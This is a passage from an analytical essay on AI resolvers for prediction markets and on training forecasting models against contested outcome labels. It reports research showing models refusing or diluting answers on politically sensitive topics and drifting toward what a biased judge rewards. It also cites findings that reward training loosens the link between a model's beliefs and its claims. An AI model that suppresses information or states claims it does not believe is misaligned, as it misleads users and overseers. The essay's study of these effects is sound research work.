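None of these figures measures how often a model was right about the event. Suppose UMA's voters are right in 80% of disputes. A model that agrees with them 89.6% of the time could be right anywhere from about 70% to 90% of the time, depending on how many of its 27 disagreements with them were mistakes. In the minerals market, a model that ruled "No" because Ukraine had no official agreement would have been marked wrong.

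High agreement may also reflect easy cases. For example, a model can often spot an answer submitted too early by checking a date. On harder cases, a model that searches the web before a vote may find Polymarket's announcement of how it interprets the rules. Voters usually follow these announcements, so the model could match their ruling without assessing the evidence independently.

Kota's May 2026 study tested whether several models judge better together. GPT-5 Nano, DeepSeek V3 and Llama 3.3 70B each received the same search results for 1,189 Kalshi questions. Their combined answers, with more weight given to confident ones, matched Kalshi's ruling 83.43% of the time. The best single model matched it 82.42% of the time, a difference of only about 12 questions.

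When the models debated, agreement with Kalshi fell to about 76%, below that of any single model. Kota attributes this to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. The models' errors had correlations between 0.53 and 0.69, which also explains why voting helped so little. On 14% of the questions, neither voting nor debate corrected the error.

Kota suggests letting AI settle only the questions on which all three models agree with high confidence, and leaving the rest to people. The models matched Kalshi on 97.87% of the high-confidence agreements, which made up 47% of the set. If the voting method's overall rate is 83.43%, its rate on the remaining 53% would be about 71%. For comparison, answering "No" to every question in the full set would score 59%.

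This is a sensible way to save human effort on routine questions. But the models are likely to pass contested political outcomes back to people, who then face the same dispute as before. Kota cites a Chainlink Labs test that showed a similar difference between subjects, in which the company's single-model resolver was 99.7% accurate on sports but only 84–85% accurate on politics and cryptocurrency. FutureSearch's resolvers did better, at about 95%, on questions the company had already screened for clarity.

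Kota's answer key also consists of Kalshi's rulings, so it includes any mistakes Kalshi's staff made. To measure accuracy on contested outcomes, researchers would need disputes that later evidence settled to both sides' satisfaction. Such disputes would be few, and probably easier to judge than the ones that remain open.

### The political lean of AI judges

Hall argues that any biases a model has are properties of the model and don't come from having a bet to protect, as a voter's can. That may not reassure losing traders, because users in his own survey saw a left-wing slant in some models. A judge that one camp considers partisan lacks the visible neutrality he asks for.

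The judges that researchers use to measure political bias may be biased themselves. For its test of political values, *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) used Grok 4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to score replies from −100 (fully right-wing) to 100 (fully left-wing). As a check, the judges also scored three replies whose leaning was known. On average, they gave the left-wing reply 50.1, the right-wing one −62.3 and the balanced one 15.5.

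So the judges placed a supposedly neutral reply somewhat to the left, although its writer may have misjudged the centre. Khetan and Khetan then tested eight models in role-played political dilemmas. Seven averaged between 25 and 39, while Grok averaged −8, which was not significantly different from zero. If the supposedly neutral reply marks the true centre, the seven would fall between about 9 and 23, still left of centre, and Grok would be at about −23. Whether Grok looks roughly neutral or clearly right-wing therefore depends on where a researcher puts the centre.

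These results concern values expressed in role play, and a model with left-wing values might still count votes correctly. A political lean is more likely to matter where a ruling depends on judgment, such as whether a raid was an "invasion" or an election was "democratic". An evaluator can test a resolver for such a lean by giving it the same invented dispute twice with the parties reversed, as Abboud and colleagues did with countries.

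Models also differ in ways unrelated to political leaning. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 AI judges compare pairs of answers on general subjects, both overall and on 87 individual qualities such as clarity. When two judges preferred different answers overall, they still agreed on 85.9% of the comparisons of individual qualities. They often disagreed overall because they weighted the same qualities differently. On factual accuracy, though, these pairs of judges agreed only 64.2% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

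Two AI judges could likewise agree about every sentence of the Iran memorandum and still differ on whether "permanent" outweighs "within 60 days". Committing to one judge in advance would settle which view prevails, but a trader who knew how each model tended to weigh such phrases could push for the more favourable one.

### Choosing a judge for a test

| | Exchange staff | Token-holder vote | AI resolver |
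|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Work for a company that earns money from traders | Many voters also trade | Has no bet, but may share errors with the model under test |
| Accuracy on contested outcomes | Unknown | Unknown, with at least one ruling that is hard to defend | Unknown, though agreement with other judges is often high |
| Openness | Known company, private discussions | Public votes, mostly anonymous voters | Evaluator can publish the model, prompt and sources |
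| Resistance to pressure | Answerable to a regulator, but one firm decides | Vulnerable to large holders | Vulnerable to planted sources |

Traders stand to gain from an exchange's rulings, but not from those an evaluator makes to test a model. An evaluator who makes fresh rulings is therefore less exposed to bribery and planted stories than one who copies Polymarket's. The main conflict of interest is instead the model developer's, particularly if the developer also supplies the AI resolver.

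Even an honest developer can get a misleading result this way, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose an AI resolver gets 10 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and two models are each right on 80 of the other 90. The first model comes from the same developer as the resolver and repeats its mistake on 8 of the 10, so it scores 88 although it is right on only 82 questions. The second is right on all 10, so it scores 80 although it is right on 90. An evaluator can check for this by having resolvers from two developers judge the same questions and seeing whether the models' ranking changes.

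## What contested labels teach a model trained on them

Several groups now train language models to forecast by rewarding them for matching the recorded outcomes of past events. Whoever ruled on those events therefore influences what the models learn as well as how they are graded. If a recorded outcome turns out to be wrong, an evaluator can correct it and recalculate the scores, but a model already trained on it is harder to correct.

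### How a resolved event becomes a reward

These groups use reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. One round of training has four steps:

1. The developer chooses an event that happened after the model's existing training data ends, and supplies only information from before a cutoff date.
2. The model works through the question several times and gives a probability each time.
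3. A resolver supplies the outcome, and a scoring rule turns each probability into a reward.
4. The training program makes the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

The event affects the model only through the resolver's answer. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a question and gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the reward is one minus the Brier score. If the resolver says yes, the attempts earn 0.36, 0.64, 0.84 and 0.96, so the program reinforces the two highest forecasts. If the resolver says no, the rewards are reversed and the program reinforces the two lowest.

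### Who decides the outcomes

The answers in a training set called OpenForesight come from newspapers and broadcasters. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, 2025) started with about 248,000 articles from Forbes, CNN, the Hindustan Times, Deutsche Welle and the Irish Times. One language model wrote up to three questions about each article and copied the answers from it word for word. A second model rejected questions that the article did not clearly answer and removed hints. This left 52,183 questions, 7% of the original number.

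The researchers used these questions, plus 2,000 from Metaculus, to train a model with 8 billion parameters. On 302 later questions from five other outlets, it got a better Brier score than an open model with 120 billion parameters. Training on OpenForesight also raised the accuracy of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B, by 25 percentage points.

Each question names an official source, but the recorded answer comes from the article. For one question, the named source is Ukraine's parliament, but the answer comes from a Guardian live blog. Chandak and colleagues gave a model the articles along with the questions, and it answered 95% of them correctly. This is good evidence that the answers match the articles, but it doesn't test whether the articles are right. The filter would reject an article that was vague about who won an election, but could accept one that confidently named a disputed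 winner.

For *Future-as-Label*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) generated 5,120 yes-or-no training questions from news reports and had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, determine the outcomes from later news and archives. They kept Gemini frozen so that training could not change it, and they discarded any question it could not resolve with high confidence.

After a 32-billion-parameter model was trained with the log score as its reward, its Brier score on 293 Metaculus questions fell from 0.247 to 0.179, a 27% improvement. Its calibration error, the average gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, roughly halved. It also beat a model with seven times as many parameters. On 500 questions made and resolved in the same way as the training set, its Brier score improved by 19%.

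Two studies from October 2026 train models both to find their own evidence and to forecast, and both treat Polymarket's rulings as the truth. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 1,028 events and had the model forecast most of them on several dates. Accuracy on later Polymarket events rose from 41.6% to 50.5%, and the Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626. This version of the Brier score adds up the squared errors for every possible answer, so it can reach 2.

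Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues (2026), in *Do Your Own Research*, used 2,113 questions, 40% of them about politics. Their model scored 0.254 on held-out questions, about the same as Claude Opus 4.5 (0.256), which costs about twenty times as much to run. They selected questions by trading volume, time to resolution and whether the price still showed real uncertainty, and none of their listed criteria exclude disputed rulings. At the overall dispute rate Mahrous found on Polymarket, about seven of the 2,113 would have been formally disputed, though the rate may be higher among political questions.

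### The best forecast is a forecast of the judge

A proper score rewards a model for forecasting the ruling, in training as in testing. Let q be the chance that an event happens, m the chance that the judge misses it if it does, and a the chance that the judge wrongly affirms it if it does not. The chance of a "yes" is then

v = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)a,

which is the formula for a named source, written in terms of the judge's errors. The best forecast is v.

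Suppose an event has a 60% chance of happening, and the judge misses half of true cases and wrongly affirms 5% of false ones. The probability that the judge says the event happened is then v = 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32. A forecast of 0.32 gets an expected score of 0.22, while the accurate forecast of 0.6 gets 0.30, and lower scores are better. Training therefore pushes the model from 0.6 towards 0.32. A forecast of 0.32 also gets the best expected log score.

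| True chance of the event | Best forecast, judge who misses 50% and wrongly affirms 5% | Best forecast, judge who errs 10% of the time either way |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.58 |
| 0.8 | 0.41 | 0.74 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

With the first judge, even a model that was certain of an event would do best by forecasting 0.5.

OpenForesight's reward adds a point for a correct answer to a version of the Brier score, so the judge also affects which answer the model gives. If the probability that an article names a candidate as the winner is v, the expected reward for giving that candidate as the answer is v + v². Suppose the opposition candidate has a 60% chance of having won, but only a 32% chance that the article names them as the winner. The expected reward is then 0.42 for answering with the opposition candidate and 1.14 for answering with the other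 candidate, who has only a 40% chance of having won.

More data doesn't remove the error, because the same judge rules on the extra questions. Across n questions like this one, the share of "yes" rulings has a standard error of √(0.32 × 0.68/n), which is 0.047 for 100 questions and 0.005 for 10,000. A larger set only makes the share more likely to be close to 0.32.

Testing the model on new questions with the same judge would not reveal the problem either. The judge would resolve about 32% of them as yes, so a model that forecast 0.32 would look perfectly calibrated. Gemini did not resolve the Metaculus questions, so Turtel and colleagues' results on those are more informative than the results on their own test set.

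The size of the error depends on whether the model can distinguish the questions the judge gets wrong from the rest. If those questions make up 5% of the training set and look like all the others, the shift of 0.28 spreads over the whole set and lowers the average forecast by only 0.014. A more capable model may detect which countries, parties or phrases predict a wrong ruling, and so learn the judge's errors more exactly.

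### Random errors and errors that favour a camp

Luck in the events themselves slows training without changing what the model should learn. If an event has a 60% chance of happening and is judged honestly, about four rulings in ten will penalise a forecast of 0.6 more than a forecast of 0.5, but the rulings, counted as 1 for yes and 0 for no, will still average 0.6. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, tested how much this matters by taking school mathematics problems with answers between 25 and 75, treating each answer as a percentage chance, and replacing it with a random draw of 0 or 100. One run produced results closer to those of a model trained on the correct answers, while the other's were closer to those of a model rewarded only for formatting its answers properly.

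Levy prefers to use market prices as labels, which avoids much of this luck. But traders forecast how the judge will rule, as they did after Venezuela's election, so a model trained on their prices would learn whatever bias they expect from the judge.

A judge who makes random mistakes pulls the best forecast towards 0.5. If 10% of rulings are wrong, whichever way the event turned out, a forecast of 0.6 becomes 0.58. This makes the model too cautious, but it favours neither camp and never moves a forecast to the other side of 0.5.

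Errors that favour one camp are more serious. Suppose a judge wrongly gives camp A half of the elections that camp B wins, and gives B 5% of those that A wins. When A's candidate has a 60% chance of winning, the forecast that scores best is 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77. When B's candidate has the same 60% chance, it is 0.32. The model learns to treat equally strong evidence differently depending on which party it supports.

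Turtel and colleagues write that their resolver's mistakes "introduce noise". As they say, the trained model can't influence the resolver, because the resolver never sees the model's answers. But the mistakes would act like random noise only if they were unrelated to politics, and they acknowledge elsewhere that automated resolution may introduce biases.

Ye and colleagues show that a common training step, dividing each reward by the spread of rewards in its group, can distort the forecasts a model learns to make even when every ruling is correct. If rewards vary twice as much after a "no" as after a "yes", the model is trained to forecast about 75% for an event with a 60% chance. Ye, Chandak and Turtel's teams all leave this step out.

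### Truthfulness data and political lean

Labels that hardly anyone disputes can also have political effects. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) studied reward models, which score other models' responses during training. They trained reward models of three sizes to prefer true statements to false ones, using four sets of facts: one from Wikipedia, one about science, one with questions that tend to elicit false answers, and one of simple statements written by AI.

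The researchers then had the reward models score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and fact set, the left-leaning statements got higher scores on average. The models strongly favoured left-leaning statements on climate, energy and labour unions, but favoured right-leaning ones on taxes and the death penalty.

Fulay and colleagues tested whether political examples in the data or writing style could explain the lean. Political examples made up about 2% of one fact set and less than 1% of each of the others, and the lean appeared even after the researchers removed the ones they found. They also trained a much simpler model that could pick up only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean on the AI-written facts, so style may explain that result, but it showed no clear match on the other three sets.

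Several other explanations remain possible. The underlying models may have learned from their original training text to associate scientific language with left-wing positions. GPT-3.5 wrote the political statements and may have made the left-leaning ones sound more factual. Some of the left-leaning statements, on a subject such as climate change, may also have been closer to the evidence.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) offers a broader explanation. It argues that aligning a model with human goals unavoidably produces a left lean, but it doesn't repeat the experiment. General training on human preferences can't directly explain the 11 cases, because the reward models in those cases had no such training.

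In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures, then rate how favourable each description was. The ratings differed between models from Arab countries, China, Russia and the West, and depended on the language of the request. Even American models differed significantly from one another on progressive values. These findings don't contradict the 2024 result, since the models differ in much besides their training on facts, but they make it unlikely that truthfulness data is the only cause of a model's politics.

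### State media and censorship

Governments can influence a model's answers by influencing the text it learns from. Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a public training set for passages that overlapped with articles the Chinese state had scripted or selected (*State media control influences large language models*, 2026). They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language portion. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, up to 24% matched.

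They then trained an open model, Llama 2 13B, further on scripted news. After only 6,400 documents, its answers in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics had a weaker effect. When asked whether China was an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered, "China is a democratic country."

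That experiment shows cause and effect in a small model, but the evidence on commercial models is less direct because their makers do not publish the training data. Nine people compared GPT-3.5's Chinese and English answers to the same questions without knowing which was which. They judged the Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3% of the time, compared with about 50% for questions that were not about China. Across 37 countries, models also tended to portray governments more favourably in the local language where the press was less free. Waight and colleagues have since replicated the main commercial-model results with newer models.

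The supply of text may be shifting in favour of governments that control their media. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (Li, Haider and colleagues, 2026) examined pages from state-owned, state-funded and public media in large web collections. In English, outlets under government editorial control supplied 39% of these pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. The recent jump came mainly from independent outlets blocking web crawlers. All these media together still made up less than 1% of the English collection, but 7.8% of the Belarusian and 17.8% of the Uyghur.

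Censorship can also remove information from a model's answers. Pan and Xu (2026) asked nine models 145 questions about Chinese politics in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. When asked in Chinese, the four Chinese models refused between 10% and 60% of the time, and the others less than 3% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist. The gap between Chinese and other models was much smaller on less sensitive topics, which makes a purely technical explanation unlikely, but Pan and Xu do not claim to prove that regulation caused it.

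In *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) gave ten models identical political requests and changed only the country involved. Chinese models refused substantially more often when the request concerned China than when it concerned a foreign or fictional country. Overall refusal rates depended heavily on which models the researchers compared, so a change within the same model is stronger evidence than a difference between two national averages.

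Counting refusals misses some of the effect. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the full DeepSeek-R1 model seldom refused outright but often left out or diluted sensitive material. The pattern isn't limited to Chinese models. In *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025), the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat refused questions asked in Russian about political figures at very high rates, though some apparent refusals may have been cases in which a model didn't know the person.

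These findings suggest two ways that training on resolved events could go wrong, though the forecasting studies don't directly support either. A resolver that looks up outcomes in one country's press may adopt that country's account. A model that avoids sensitive subjects may also write few questions about them, which would leave those subjects mostly out of the training set. DeepSeek-V3 wrote OpenForesight's questions, but evidence about how another DeepSeek model answers users cannot establish that V3 avoided sensitive subjects when writing them.

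### From predicting a verdict to asserting it

A model can predict that Polymarket will rule for Maduro and still state that González got more votes, as traders often do. The calculation with 0.6 and 0.32 shows which forecast the reward favors, but it doesn't show that the model's factual claims will change too. The four studies of training on resolved events measured forecasting skill, not what the models later said about disputed events.

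Contested labels could plausibly affect how a model answers questions outside forecasting. In Turtel and colleagues' method, training adjusts all the reasoning that led to a forecast as well as the final number. If a model often earns rewards after reasoning that an electoral commission's count settles the matter, it may become more likely to say so elsewhere. Chandak and colleagues also found that training on forecasts improved calibration on tests of general knowledge and science. This is evidence that the training affects how confidently a model answers factual questions, but not that the model learns the judge's particular mistakes.

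Rewards can also weaken the link between what a model claims and what it appears to know. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured the association between the information a model had and the claims it made, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect). Training on human feedback reduced it from 0.575 to 0.269, while the model's estimates of the truth seemed to change much less. The reward reflected users' satisfaction, so the finding may not apply to training on election rulings. But an evaluator who tested only a model's forecasts, or only its claims, could miss a change in the other.

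A direct test would be to train two copies of a model on the same questions, but with opposite rulings on the contested ones. The evaluator would then ask each copy who got more votes, in an ordinary conversation that doesn't mention a market or a judge. The disputes would need to come after the model's original training data ends, or both copies might repeat claims from that data. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a related design, in which researchers train a reward model on deliberately biased preferences and check whether the bias passes to models trained on the responses it selects.

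If the copies gave different answers, the rulings would have changed their claims. If their answers differed only when they forecast a ruling, the copies would have learned to predict the judge without adopting the judge's view. Waight and colleagues' experiment shows that adding text can change a model's claims, but applying that result to rewards is still an inference.

### Varied sources

Drawing rulings from sources with different leanings can turn a bias into something closer to random error. Suppose the judge who favours A rules on half the training questions about B's candidates, and a judge who favours B to the same degree rules on the other half. For a B candidate with a 60% chance of winning, the best forecast is then the average of 0.32 and 0.77, or about 0.55. This forecast is too cautious, but it no longer favours either camp.

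The improvement depends on an even mix and on the model not knowing which source will decide the outcome. If a question names the source, the best forecast is again 0.32 for one and 0.77 for the other. Those forecasts accurately predict what each source will report, so the model is wrong only if it presents them as chances of winning.

An even mix of sources is hard to get by collecting whatever is available. The English-language sample in Li and colleagues' study of Russian and Ukrainian state media had 215,984 Russian articles and 4,066 Ukrainian ones. OpenForesight trains on five outlets and tests on five others, which helps show that the model hasn't just learned one newsroom's habits. But each question gets its answer from a single article, so the answer isn't checked against another outlet's reporting.

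Li and colleagues also tested how varied sources affect models' answers when the models look things up. They asked four older models who owned disputed territories, and gave them state media articles from either one claimant or all of them. Using articles from all the claimants made answers more consistent across languages, but also produced the lowest agreement with Wikipedia. The researchers call that agreement factuality, although Wikipedia's account of contested borders is itself a judgment.

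### Recorded provenance

A developer can keep a record of who decided each answer, which documents they relied on, and whether anyone disputed the ruling. The developer can then use it to remove or relabel a group of questions later. US agencies could ask to see the record under memorandum M-26-04.

The record also lets the developer reword a contested question to name the source of its ruling, so that both sides can accept the label. This seems to be the best way to keep a model from learning a disputed ruling as fact, because the training set no longer presents it as fact.

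Some developers already filter text by its origin. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes extra filtering of Russian-language web pages to remove state propaganda, partly because Russian law suppresses opposing views on subjects such as gay rights. That is a better reason than disliking the views, since the law makes the surviving text a poor sample of what Russians think. But a forecaster needs to know what the Russian government says, and labelling its statements instead of deleting them all would keep that evidence.

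Labels of origin have limits too. Only 12% of the documents that Waight and colleagues matched to Chinese state-coordinated text came from known government or news sites, so a list of such sites would miss most copies. Classifications can also change. In 2025, the database that Li and colleagues used changed its label for the US Agency for Global Media, which runs Voice of America, from independent to state-controlled. The database also classes Al Jazeera English, one of OpenForesight's test sources, as state-controlled. A developer should therefore record the outlet and the date as well as the classification.

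### Several resolvers

Adding resolvers helps only if they make different mistakes. This example again uses the event with a 60% chance and assumes that the resolvers err independently given the true outcome. "Same lean" means each resolver misses half of true cases and wrongly affirms 5% of false ones, and "opposite lean" reverses those two rates.

| Resolvers | Best forecast | Share of questions kept |
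|---|---|---|
| One | 0.32 | 100% |
| Majority of three with the same lean | 0.30 | 100% |
| Three with the same lean, unanimous rulings only | 0.15 | 49% |
| Two with opposite leans, agreed rulings only | 0.59 | 50% |

Three resolvers with the same lean do slightly worse than one, because voting removes most of the wrong "yes" rulings but none of the bias against cases where the event happened. Keeping only unanimous rulings makes the result much worse, because the resolvers nearly always agree when the event did not happen and often disagree when it did, so this filter removes mostly cases where it happened. Turtel and colleagues' rule of discarding uncertain cases could have a similar effect if Gemini were less confident about one camp's victories than the other's.

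Two resolvers with opposite leans together come close to the true probability, as bridging does. Models from different countries might supply such a pair, since Buyl and colleagues found that these models portray political figures differently. A developer would still need to check that the models differ on the facts in question, not just in their portrayals of political figures, and that neither refuses to answer.

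The figure of 0.59 also depends on each resolver sometimes ruling against its own side. If one always follows the electoral council and the other always follows the opposition, they agree only when the council and the opposition do. The developer would then have no label for an election like Venezuela's and could train the model only on what each side announced.
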